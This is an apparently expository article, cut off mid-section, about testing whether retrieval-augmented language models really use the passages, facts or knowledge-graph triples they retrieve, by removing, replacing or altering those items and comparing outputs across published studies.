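# Interpreting retrieval-augmented language models by changing what they retrieve

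## What a retrieval-augmented model conditions on

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up text in an external store and conditions its output on that text. The store may hold encyclopedia articles, a firm's internal documents, a database of facts or a collection of worked examples. A language model without retrieval has only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whatever it can produce from them alone is its parametric memory. Retrieval adds a second memory, which people can read and edit. The technique is now common, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) lists uses from everyday ChatGPT questions to medicine and law.

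Developers and researchers have often explained a model's output by pointing to the text it received, since anyone can read that text. The model may have relied on the text, but it may also have produced the same words from its weights alone. Researchers test the explanation by changing the text and comparing outputs.

### From question to answer

*Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) divides a retrieval-augmented model into two parts. The retriever selects items from the store, and the generator, a language model, writes the output from the original input and the retrieved items.

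In an invented example, a user asks in what year keepers first lit a certain lighthouse. The developers have already split their documents into passages and indexed them. For example, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) splits the December 2018 Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. The retriever uses the question as a query and scores passages against it. BM25, an older method, scores passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. A dense retriever converts the query and each passage into vectors and uses their inner product as the score.

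The retriever passes the top few passages to the generator, three in this example. Passage A, from a history of the harbour, and Passage B, from a register of lights, both give the year as 1874. Passage C describes the ferry to the same island. It contains no date and ranked highly only because it repeats the island's name. The generator takes the question and these passages as input and outputs "1874".

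In this one-shot arrangement, retrieval finishes before the generator starts writing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from agentic retrieval. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) describes agentic retrieval as a process in which the model decides when and how to search and adapts to the results, often over several rounds. Agentic retrieval makes experiments harder to control, because editing a passage in the first round can change the query in the second, so that an experimenter who meant to alter one item ends up altering several.

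### The RAG formula

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, wrote the two steps, retrieve and then predict, as a single probability. Lewis and colleagues built their retrieval-augmented generation model, RAG for short, on the same decomposition:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here x is the input, y the output and z one document in the store. The first factor, p(z|x), is the probability that the retriever assigns to z given x, which grows with the exponential of the inner product of their vectors. The second, p(y|x,z), is the probability that the generator produces y given x and z. The sum over documents is therefore an average of the generator's predictions, weighted by the retriever's probabilities. Summing over 21 million passages would take too much computation, so Lewis and colleagues kept only the top five or ten.

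Suppose that, in the lighthouse example, the retriever gives A, B and C weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the generator assigns "1874" a probability of 0.9 when it reads A, 0.9 when it reads B and 0.3 when it reads C. The total is 0.45 + 0.36 + 0.03, or 0.84. Passage C has no date in it, so the 0.3 must come from the generator's parameters, by recall or by a good guess. Parametric memory is also available when the generator reads A. A generator that had met the date many times in training might assign 0.9 whichever passage it read, and the total would then be 0.9 even though the passages contributed nothing. The weights p(z|x) describe only what the retriever preferred. The generator's use of a passage is part of p(y|x,z), which does not separate it from parametric memory.

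Lewis and colleagues tried two versions. RAG-Sequence applies the formula to the whole output, as if one document were responsible for all of it. RAG-Token applies it afresh at each token (a word or piece of a word), so that different documents can dominate at different points:

p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) p(y_i|x,z,y_1…y_{i−1})

Training partly links the two factors. REALM's training raises a document's score when the correct output is more probable given that document than on average across the retrieved documents. Guu and colleagues also added an empty "null document" to the retrieved set, so that training could assign credit to it when a prediction needs no retrieval. Many later systems combine a ready-made retriever with a ready-made generator, which does not ensure that the generator relies most on the documents the retriever ranks highest. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in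 RAG with Local Explanations* reports mismatches between the two in over 70% of queries in some set-ups, counting only the top three documents. A high rank is therefore poor evidence that the generator used a passage.

### How the items reach the generator

Lewis and colleagues joined the question to one document at a time, ran the generator on each pair and mixed the resulting probabilities. *REPLUG* (2023) applies the same scheme to a language model whose internals are inaccessible. It puts each document in front of the input in a separate run and averages the outputs, weighted by retrieval score. In both methods, the generator processes only one document per run, so it cannot take into account whether two documents agree.

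The most common method today is simpler. The developer pastes the retrieved text into the prompt without changing the model. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) writes this as p(x_i | [R(x_<i); x_<i]), where x_<i is the text so far, R(x_<i) is the document retrieved for it, and the brackets denote concatenation. With a BM25 retriever and no further training, this improved text prediction as much as using a model two to three times larger. The paper used a single document. With several in one prompt, there is no longer a sum over z. The generator computes one probability given all the passages at once, with no explicit weight on any of them. It can compare and combine the passages, but their order is now part of the input.

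*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) uses an intermediate approach called Fusion-in-Decoder. An encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question, and a decoder attends to all the encoded passages jointly while it writes the answer. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of passages, so the model could use a hundred. Increasing the number from ten to a hundred raised accuracy by 6% on one set of trivia questions. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that shuffling the passages leaves the prediction unchanged, because the encoder takes no account of a passage's position. An experiment on passage order would therefore reveal nothing about this model, though it would be quite informative for a model that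 reads the passages in a prompt.

RETRO, short for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, takes in retrieved text through a separate encoder rather than through the prompt. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, split the running text into chunks of 64 tokens and retrieved, for each chunk, similar chunks from the store along with the text that followed them. The encoder turns this retrieved text into vectors. At every third layer from the sixth onward, the main network uses the vectors through cross-attention, in which each position in the new text draws on a weighted mixture of them. The text retrieved for one chunk helps the model predict the next chunk. RETRO also runs with retrieval switched off and then performs almost as well as an ordinary model of its size, so experimenters can use that setting as a control. Borgeaud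 and colleagues used RETRO's prediction loss to study how much its gain from retrieval depends on shared wording.

An older design, the nearest-neighbour language model kNN-LM, finds stored contexts that resemble the current one, looks up which token followed each, and mixes the resulting distribution into the model's own: p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM. The network itself does not read the retrieved text. When Borgeaud and colleagues rebuilt kNN-LM, the best λ on their data was about 0.12. The formula shows the store's share of the final probability. The other designs don't make this share visible, but their networks can work with the text they retrieve.

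### Passages, facts and exemplars

Most experiments use passages of prose a few sentences long. A passage usually contains much more than the answer, so the generator also conditions on the passage's style, its length and the facts around the answer.

A knowledge graph stores facts in a barer form, as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (lighthouse, first lit, 1874). *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (2020) turned triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, into sentences and added them to REALM's retrieval corpus. It also tried the raw triples, to check whether rewriting them as sentences helped. The two conditions differ only in surface form.

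An exemplar is a retrieved input with its output, or an output alone, meant as a pattern to follow. Borgeaud and colleagues mention translation systems that look up the most similar sentence already translated and use its translation to guide the new one. Lewis and colleagues compare RAG with "retrieve-and-edit" methods, which fetch a training pair and revise its output. For the lighthouse, an exemplar might be a question about another lighthouse with the answer "1902". It contains nothing about the right year, but it could well be why the model writes just "1874" instead of a full sentence.

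### Why readable items looked like explanations

Storing knowledge as text seems to make a model easier to interpret, because the provenance of knowledge held in weights is "difficult to trace" (*To Memorize or to Retrieve*, 2026). Guu and colleagues presented retrieval as a more modular and interpretable way to capture knowledge. Lewis and colleagues argued that raw text makes the memory "human-readable, lending a form of interpretability to our model", and Ram and colleagues listed a natural mechanism for attributing sources among the benefits. A survey from October 2026, *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, makes a similar argument, that retrieval lets users trace the origins of outputs, but concedes that models sometimes override the retrieved facts.

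Borgeaud and colleagues added that the retrieved neighbours can be modified as well as inspected, and they showed samples from RETRO with and without retrieval. Given an opening about beavers, RETRO stayed on the subject with retrieval but soon drifted to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos without it.

The best early evidence came from an experiment that Lewis and colleagues ran to show that their model was easy to update. They built a second index from a December 2016 snapshot of Wikipedia, without changing the model's weights. They listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between that date and December 2018, and asked the model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index in turn.

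| Index in use | Answer correct for 2016 | Answer correct for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights and the questions were identical in both rows, so the change of index must account for the large change in answers.

Because the experiment replaced every passage at once, it cannot show which passage an answer depended on, or whether one passage would have been enough. The model could have named the 12% who were out of office by 2018 from parametric memory, or from 2018 articles that still mention a predecessor. The experiment also depends on Lewis and colleagues having picked facts on which the two snapshots disagree. If they had asked for the capital of Peru, the model would have answered Lima with either index, whether it had read the answer or recalled it.

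The same paper also reports evidence of recall. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RAG answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that can only copy spans from documents would score zero on those questions. Lewis and colleagues note that clues in the documents may have helped with some of these answers, so 11.8% is not a clean measure of memory.

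When asked to write a quiz clue for "Hemingway", RAG-Token mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. Lewis and colleagues computed how much each of the five retrieved documents contributed to the prediction of each token. The document naming the first novel contributed most when the model wrote "Sun", and the one naming the second contributed most when the model began that title. After the first token of each title, the contributions became more even. The researchers then gave "The Sun" to BART, the generator they had started from, without any documents, and it completed the title. The documents seem to have led the model to mention these novels, and its weights could complete the titles.

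### Support, influence and origin

Three questions run together when people say that a passage explains an answer.

A reader can tell whether an item supports the output by comparing the two texts, without running the model. A and B support "1874", and C does not. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this kind of attribution corroborative, and they observe that checking a stated fact against outside sources does little to explain why the model stated it.

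Whether an item changed the output is a causal question that can be answered by comparing runs. Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution. They mainly had training data in mind, and *ContextCite* (2024) applies their distinction between influence and support to text in the prompt. An item can influence an answer without supporting it. For example, if the generator garbles passage A and writes "1847", A influenced the answer, but no passage supports it.

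Whether the output came from the item is a question of origin, or provenance. For example, "1874" may have come from the passages or from parametric memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document also helped cause the statement. In its example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and found a document to match. The output is the same in both cases, so origin cannot be observed directly. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) therefore defines origin by an intervention on the value that the passages give.

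Influence on an answer is easily mistaken for being its source. The exemplar whose answer is "1902" may shape the form of "1874" without supplying the year. A source can also appear to have no influence. Suppose that the generator does take the year from the passages. It can get 1874 from either A or B, so deleting only one of them makes that passage look as if it had no influence, although the answer came from the pair.

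Memory can also affect how a model reasons over a document without supplying the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) found that models reasoned less well over documents when the people and places in them were made fictitious. If the models had been reciting from memory, their wrong answers on the altered documents should have matched the facts of the originals. Such matches made up only 1.0% of failures on reasoning questions for one 7-billion-parameter model and 2.5% for another.

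*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Passage A is a very plausible explanation of "1874", and it would be just as plausible if the generator had ignored it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations can't show how a model worked, because human judgement measures plausibility. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "interpretable by design" as a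 claim to verify. They give the example of attention weights, which researchers had read as explanations until tests cast doubt on them. Retrieved passages similarly appear to explain a model's output.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a family of tests that erase the parts of the input an explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes. Such tests rely on the assumption that the parts contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Passages A and B violate this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and inputs. A retrieved passage might then be a good guide to a model's answers about newly elected presidents but a poor one to its answers about capital cities.

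## Removing and replacing whole retrieved items

The simplest way to test whether an output depends on retrieved items is to remove the items, or replace them with unrelated ones, and run the model again. Reported results differ widely. In one system, random paragraphs worked about as well as retrieved ones, while in another, deleting a single passage halved the share of correct answers.

### Random paragraphs in place of retrieved ones

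Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system for ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A typical question is how jellyfish function without brains. Their retriever, adapted from REALM's, selected seven Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The generator learned general language from old books before training on ELI5 with retrieved paragraphs in its input. The system ranked first on the public ELI5 leaderboard.

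The researchers then reran the finished system with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that an answer shares with a human-written reference. The score was 24.42 with retrieved paragraphs and 24.20 with random ones.

They also counted the words that each answer shared with the retrieved paragraphs. When the generator received those paragraphs, its answers shared 52.3% of their words and 9.0% of their word pairs with them. When it received random paragraphs instead, its answers still shared 51.2% and 8.5% with the retrieved paragraphs. When the researchers counted only nouns and numbers that did not appear in the question, the overlap was 34.4% for answers written from the retrieved paragraphs and 31.7% for answers written from random ones. Nearly all of the overlap would therefore have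 occurred without the retrieved paragraphs, so overlap alone does not show that an answer borrowed from them.

Human judges had trouble telling the answers apart. At one setting of the generator, 40% of ratings favoured the answer from retrieved paragraphs, 33% favoured the answer from random ones, and 27% were ties. At a setting that produced more varied text, the figures were 31%, 37% and 32%. The judges said long technical answers were hard to assess, so they may have missed a modest difference. They did detect a large one, preferring human-written answers to generated ones by 68% to 14% at the first setting and 72% to 17% at the second.

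The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence, as Krishna and colleagues themselves showed. On the validation set, an answer that repeated the question five times scored 20.0, above the 16.1 of Lewis and colleagues' RAG model. The longest human answer scored 21.2 against the other human answers, below the system's 24.4. ROUGE-L could therefore easily miss a change in an answer's facts.

The researchers think this happened mainly because the training data had made retrieval unnecessary. For each of 300 validation questions, they found the seven most similar training questions and asked crowd workers to compare them with the validation question. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and every one had a training question on a similar topic. A generator trained on answers to the same question can draw on parametric memory. When given random paragraphs, for example,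 the model still answered a question about protecting electronics from solar flares by describing a Faraday cage.

Krishna and colleagues suspect a further cause. The human answers in ELI5 share little wording with the retrieved paragraphs, because they were written by Reddit users who were not summarising Wikipedia. A generator trained on such pairs gains little from copying. Both explanations are plausible, but the scores do not confirm the one about paraphrases. ROUGE-L was 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.8 on those without one, although the second group had only 53 questions. Running the random-paragraph control on each group separately would be a more direct test.

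Other systems on the leaderboard had a similar problem. BART scored 20.6 on the test set without retrieval, and two systems that added retrieval to BART scored 17.4 and 14.1. The leaderboard also had a combined score, which counted an answer's ROUGE-L only if annotators had marked the top retrieved page as relevant. A team could have done well on this score by submitting a retriever and an unconnected generator, because it did not measure whether retrieval contributed to the answer. Krishna and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report a control with random documents.

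### Corrupting a whole knowledge graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, ran a similar test on four models that use knowledge graphs. These models choose among given options rather than write text. Two of them, RN and MHGRN, answer multiple-choice commonsense questions. They encode the question and a candidate answer as text, encode the part of the graph that connects the concepts mentioned, and combine the two into a score. Their graph, ConceptNet, holds triples such as (child, AtLocation, classroom). The other two, KGCN and RippleNet, recommend music or films using a graph of facts about the items. All four use attention over the graph, and developers had offered that attention as an explanation of the predictions.

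The researchers trained each model on the original graph, froze its weights and then altered every edge of the graph, where an edge is one triple. They used five methods:

- Relation swapping exchanges the relations of two randomly chosen edges.
- Relation replacement gives an edge the relation that a separate scoring model considers least likely for its two entities.
- Edge rewiring connects an entity to another one that was not its neighbour.
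- Edge deletion removes edges until only ten remain in the whole graph.
- A learned policy also replaces relations. Reinforcement learning trains it to keep the model's task performance high while choosing among the least likely relations.

To measure how far the meaning of the graph had changed, they defined an aggregated triple score:

ATS(G, G′) = (1/|T′|) Σ s_G(e₁, r, e₂)

The sum runs over the triples T′ of the altered graph G′. The function s_G, taken from a model trained to predict links in the original graph G, estimates how likely each triple is to belong in G. A graph full of implausible triples therefore scores near 0. Two other measures compare the graphs' structure, one using clustering coefficients (how densely an entity's neighbours are connected to one another) and the other using degrees (the number of edges at each entity). For each measure, the researchers compute the distance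 d between the two graphs' values and report 1 − d/(d + 1), which is 1 for identical structure and approaches 0 as the graphs diverge.

The table gives results for one model on each dataset. CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA results are accuracy in per cent. Last.FM and MovieLens results are AUC in per cent, the chance that the model ranks an item the user chose above one the user did not choose.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA (MHGRN) | OpenBookQA (MHGRN) | Last.FM (RippleNet) | MovieLens (RippleNet) |
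|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.41 | 62.00 | 50.75 | 91.30 |
| Original | 57.21 | 68.00 | 56.23 | 97.46 |
| Relation swapping | 53.42 | 67.30 | 56.23 | 97.46 |
| Relation replacement | 52.22 | 67.60 | 56.22 | 97.45 |
| Edge rewiring | 52.22 | 67.00 | 53.74 | 93.42 |
| Edge deletion | 51.00 | 67.60 | 45.98 | 90.22 |
| Learned policy | 55.52 | 67.70 | 56.28 | 97.25 |

On CommonsenseQA, the graph improved performance by 3.8 points. Each of the four simple methods eliminated this gain, while the learned policy preserved part of it and lowered the ATS from 0.940 to 0.314. On OpenBookQA, no method reduced performance by more than a point, and the learned policy barely reduced it even though it lowered the ATS from 0.934 to 0.248.

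The OpenBookQA result for edge deletion is odd because a graph with only ten edges left provides almost no information. Another control helps explain it. When the researchers replaced the encoded graph with a vector of zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.40, 4.4 points above the text-only model. Most of the graph's apparent benefit on this dataset therefore remained without any graph at test time, and may have come from differences in how the two models trained.

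The recommenders' scores barely depended on what the relations were called. Swapping or replacing relations changed RippleNet's scores by at most 0.01 points. Rewiring and deletion both lowered its scores, so it did depend on which items were connected. KGCN's scores hardly changed even with rewiring, but deletion removed almost all of its benefit from the graph on Last.FM and more than all of it on MovieLens.

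Raman and colleagues conclude that the models do not use graphs as people would. The results for relation labels support this, at least for the recommenders and on OpenBookQA. The learned policy searches for corrupted graphs on which the model still does well, so its success shows only that such graphs exist, not that corruption is usually harmless. On CommonsenseQA, corruption without the search was quite harmful.

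The researchers also tested the models' explanations. They took questions that MHGRN had answered correctly, 30 from each dataset for each version of the graph, and extracted the path that received the most attention for each answer option. Three people rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and answer. With the original graph, the average ratings for making sense were 0.360 on CommonsenseQA and 0.357 on OpenBookQA, and for relevance only 0.081 and 0.111. With the graph from the learned policy, the paths made less sense on OpenBookQA (0.199) but about as much on CommonsenseQA (0.353), and relevance stayed close to 0.1. The raters agreed only slightly, but the paths seem to have been poor explanations even with the original graph.

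### Graphs in a language model's prompt

Current systems usually write the retrieved triples into the prompt of a general-purpose language model. Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, tested this setup with the same four simple perturbations, on questions that need paragraph-long answers. Retrieved facts still reduced the number of false statements when part of the graph was corrupt.

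Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested the effect of replacing triples that were not needed to reach an answer. Each of the 125 questions came with a formal query that identified the needed triples, called the answer path. The prompt held 50 triples, of which an average of 23 belonged to the path. The rest were true facts about nearby entities. Canedo replaced all of the rest with triples from an unrelated question and left the path in place. Averaged over four models, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, changed by +0.003. The models' recall of the answers does not explain this null result, because on the 48 questions they could not answer unaided, the change was +0.015, with a confidence interval that included zero.

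Removing the path by giving the models another question's entire set of triples lowered F1 from 0.579 to 0.005. However, the prompt restricted the models to the provided facts. With no facts, the same prompt produced an F1 of 0.035, whereas a plain request to answer from their own knowledge produced 0.299. Much of the fall therefore came from models following the instruction and not answering from memory. Under a prompt that permitted outside knowledge, F1 was 0.231 with the wrong triples and 0.627 with the right ones. Almost all of the 0.231 came from memory, since F1 with the wrong triples was 0.551 on questions that the models could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest.

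Canedo's initial comparison was misleading because it gave the strict instruction only to the models that received a graph. The graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions that needed three linked facts and by 0.338 on those that needed four. When both groups received the strict instruction, the graph raised F1 by 0.268 and 0.147 respectively, and Canedo retracted the earlier finding. The 0.147 gain rests on 12 questions and is not statistically significant. Because the strict instruction discourages the models without a graph from using memory, the corrected figures overstate how much the graph helps a model that can also draw on what it knows.

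A language model can answer many questions without a graph. *Deliberation on Priors* (2025) compares a full graph-based system built on GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 alone. F1 fell from 80.1 to 54.6 on one set of questions and from 69.4 to 48.9 on another, so GPT-4.1 alone kept more than two thirds of the full system's score on both.

A system's score may therefore hold up after deletion even though its answers now come from somewhere else. *ARIA* (2026) reports this for a materials science system. Deleting 80% of the graph's edges lowered the system's score only from 0.753 to 0.662, but the share of questions it handled with its most reliable type of graph evidence fell from 85% to 40%, and it used reasoning by analogy for the rest. The system in *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) goes back to the source text when the graph does not contain enough evidence, and its accuracy stayed nearly level as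 the experimenters removed or falsified triples. Accuracy declined in systems that could not do this. It also fell steadily in *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025) as the experimenters removed more of the paths that support the answers.

Random deletion can make a question unanswerable, and a wrong answer then reveals nothing about how well the system reasons. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, avoided this by deleting only triples that other triples imply. For example, they could remove the statement that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother if the graph still recorded that Jeremy Bieber is the father of both. Most systems struggled to recover the missing answers. They also replaced entity names with arbitrary numbers so that a model could not recognise the people and places. Restoring the names raised scores substantially, which suggests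 that some of what looked like reasoning over the graph was recall from the model's memory.

Deletion does not always do harm. *Less is More* (2025) removed 40% of the entities and relations from graphs that language models had built, targeting duplicates and likely errors, and four graph-based systems improved. False triples tend to do more damage than missing ones. In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024), replacing random entities in the prompt hurt answers more than deleting them did. In *ARIA*, the most harmful corruption was inverting a relation, for example from "enables" to "inhibits", because the system then gave wrong answers, whereas a deletion would have left it without an answer. Experiments that change a single value in a passage build on this difference between false and missing information.

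### Removing one passage

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) changed one retrieved passage at a time. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and gave the model the five passages that BM25 ranked highest. The model had to return an answer, a confidence level and a list of the passages it had relied on. The researchers then ran the model again after deleting one passage, replacing it with a related passage that did not support the answer, or adding a second copy of it. They repeated the experiment on a similar dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, and with a second model, GPT-5.2. The table shows the share of correct answers.

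| Change to the chosen passage | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA (200 questions) | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA (100) | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.540 | 0.690 |
| Removed | 0.285 | 0.390 | 0.480 |
| Replaced | 0.270 | 0.370 | 0.490 |
| Duplicated | 0.585 | 0.510 | 0.670 |

Removal and replacement both did large and roughly equal harm in all three settings. In a separate run on about 99 HotpotQA questions, Jain and Vedam replaced the deleted passage with a random one, one similar to the question, or one similar to the deleted passage. The share of correct answers was 0.354 in each case. Losing the original passage seems to have mattered much more than what replaced it.

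When choosing a passage, the researchers preferred one that the model had listed as used and that the dataset marks as supporting the answer. This favours a large effect, and a passage picked at random from the five would probably have mattered less.

Qwen-3 8B answered 58.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with five passages and 22.0% in a control with none. Removing the one chosen passage therefore lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing all five. The comparison is not quite even, because the model could answer from its own knowledge in the control, while the removal runs kept the instruction to use only the provided context. For example, when the model lost the passage on the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake, it changed its answer for the county's population from the correct 9,984 to "Unknown". Given what Canedo found about such instructions, the model may have known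 some of the answers it no longer gave after the removal.

GPT-5.2 kept about 70% of its correct answers after a removal, compared with about half for Qwen-3 8B. GPT-5.2 may have more of the answers stored in its weights, or it may be better at inferring them from the remaining passages. Running GPT-5.2 without retrieval would help separate these possibilities.

Jain and Vedam also measured changes in the model's output that leave the answer the same. Their "trace divergence" combines changes in the answer, in the stated confidence and in the list of passages the model says it used. With Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA, it was 0.632 after removal and 0.074 after duplication. The removal figure is high partly because the model can no longer list a passage that is gone. The duplication figure is more informative, because the model's account of its sources or its confidence sometimes changed even though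 the share of correct answers stayed at exactly 0.585.

Deleting one passage at a time can miss a model's reliance on a pair of passages, such as the two lighthouse passages that both give 1874. Jain and Vedam tested for this on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages. They removed each passage separately and then both together. On seven questions (13.7%), the model kept its answer when either passage was removed alone but lost it when both were removed. In one of these, the model had to name a book series, which it could identify from either the article on the *Animorphs* series or the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*.

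Removing one supporting passage lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. But when the researchers compared the joint removal with the worse of the two single removals on each question, the joint removal lowered F1 by only 0.046 more on average. On a typical question, then, one passage accounted for nearly all of the loss, and which passage it was varied from question to question. The single-removal averages are much smaller than the joint one because each includes many questions where the other passage was the crucial one. Single removals therefore locate the important passage most of the time, provided that the experimenter tries every passage. Methods that score each passage build on such removals and have to deal with the remaining cases.

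### Why the results differ

Krishna and colleagues replaced every retrieved paragraph and saw almost no effect, while Jain and Vedam removed one passage and saw a large effect. The most important reason for the difference is how much retrieval had helped in the first place, since removing an item usually can't lower performance by more than the retrieved items had raised it. Retrieval raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA by 36 points, but the graph raised MHGRN's by only 3.8 points on CommonsenseQA and 6 on OpenBookQA. On ELI5, some systems did better without retrieval.

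Training explains part of this difference. The ELI5 generator had been trained on answers to near-copies of the test questions. The graph models had also been trained on their tasks, and their text encoder could answer more than half of the questions on its own. Jain and Vedam instructed general-purpose models to rely on the passages, and their questions covered details that an 8-billion-parameter model often has not learned.

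The tasks also differ in how clearly their scores reflect the loss of retrieved text. A HotpotQA answer is a name, a number or a short phrase, and the model either gives it or does not. A question such as why boats are white has many acceptable answers, and an answer can lose a fact from a retrieved paragraph without scoring lower on ROUGE-L. Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide a loss, because a model can pick the right option for poor reasons.

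The result also depends on which items are replaced. On the same questions, Canedo obtained a null result by replacing only the triples off the answer path and a collapse by replacing all of the triples. Neither result is a general measure of how much language models depend on retrieved graphs.

Replacing a retrieved item also adds new text to the prompt, which can affect the answer even if it is irrelevant. In *Rethinking Relevance*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B a document that contained the answer, then added others that the retriever had ranked highly but that did not help. Adding 18 of these lowered accuracy from 56.42% to 37.81%. But adding 15 random Wikipedia documents to four retrieved ones raised accuracy from 18.66% to 25.30%. Llama 2 is an old model, and Canedo saw no such sensitivity to irrelevant triples in much newer ones. Still, an experimenter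 who replaces a misleading passage with a random one could improve the answer and wrongly conclude that the model did not need retrieval. A control needs to match the original text's length and position so that only the content differs.

### What paired changes reveal about failures

Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, used such controls to study wrong answers. A wrong answer may come from a missing passage or a distracting one, and each needs a different repair. Du started from 19,981 questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, found 11,105 suitable failures by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and sampled 1,200 of them by a rule fixed in advance. Of these, 1,190 failed again when rerun.

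Du tried up to two changes on each failure. One added the supporting passages that the retriever had missed, and the other deleted passages that did not support the answer, after a separate model had checked them. Where both changes were possible, Du ran the generator with neither, with each alone and with both. In 590 failures, the retriever had missed no supporting passages, so Du could only test deletion.

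Adding missing support repaired 197 of 600 failures (32.8%), and deleting unhelpful passages repaired 162 of 1,190 failures (13.6%). In a separate sample, Du compared each change with a sham that put irrelevant text of the same length in the same place. Adding real support repaired 22.3 percentage points more failures than its sham, and removing unhelpful content repaired 10.1 points more. Most of the benefit therefore came from the passages' content rather than from a change in prompt length.

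The two changes together sort the failures into groups:

| What repaired the answer | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that Du tried | 769 | 64.6% |
| Adding support | 152 | 12.8% |
| Deleting unhelpful passages | 128 | 10.8% |
| Only both changes together | 89 | 7.5% |
| Either change alone | 25 | 2.1% |
| Inconsistent (for example, one change undid the other) | 27 | 2.3% |

The 89 failures that needed both changes correspond to the seven questions in Jain and Vedam's paired test. An experimenter who tried only one change at a time would have classified these failures as unfixable.

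The largest group consists of 481 failures in which the prompt already contained all of the annotated support and deletion did not help, so better retrieval would probably not have fixed them. Some of these answers may have been acceptable, because Du counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference or a listed alternative.

Du trained classifiers to diagnose failures from the question, the passages and the wrong answer. The classifiers had some success at predicting whether a particular change would repair the answer. But they predicted the full pattern of responses to the changes correctly for 63.7% of failures, slightly less than the 64.6% from always guessing the most common pattern. A stronger classifier might do better, but with those Du tried, the only way to find out what would repair an answer was to make the changes.

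The diagnosis also depends on the generator. Du repeated the experiment with four small models on the same 600 questions. Adding support repaired 10.2% to 33.4% of eligible failures, and deletion repaired 2.4% to 12.8%. When two models had both failed a question that lacked support, they showed the same pattern of responses only 54% to 69% of the time. For example, all four models initially failed to name Venice as the birthplace of a Baroque composer. Deleting unhelpful passages was enough to correct three of them, but Mistral 7B needed the missing support.

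## Changing a fact in the retrieved text

If a model answers "1874" after retrieving a passage that dates a lighthouse to 1874, the answer could come from the passage or from the model's memory. An experimenter can test this by changing the year in the passage to 1891 and asking again. The passage and the model's memory now give different answers, so the output shows which one the model used. Deleting the passage doesn't show this, because the model might then recall 1874 from memory even if it had read the year from the passage before.

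### Entity substitution

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated this kind of edit in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Their software takes questions that each come with an answer and a passage containing it, keeps those whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage. In one example, the software replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. The model still answers "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

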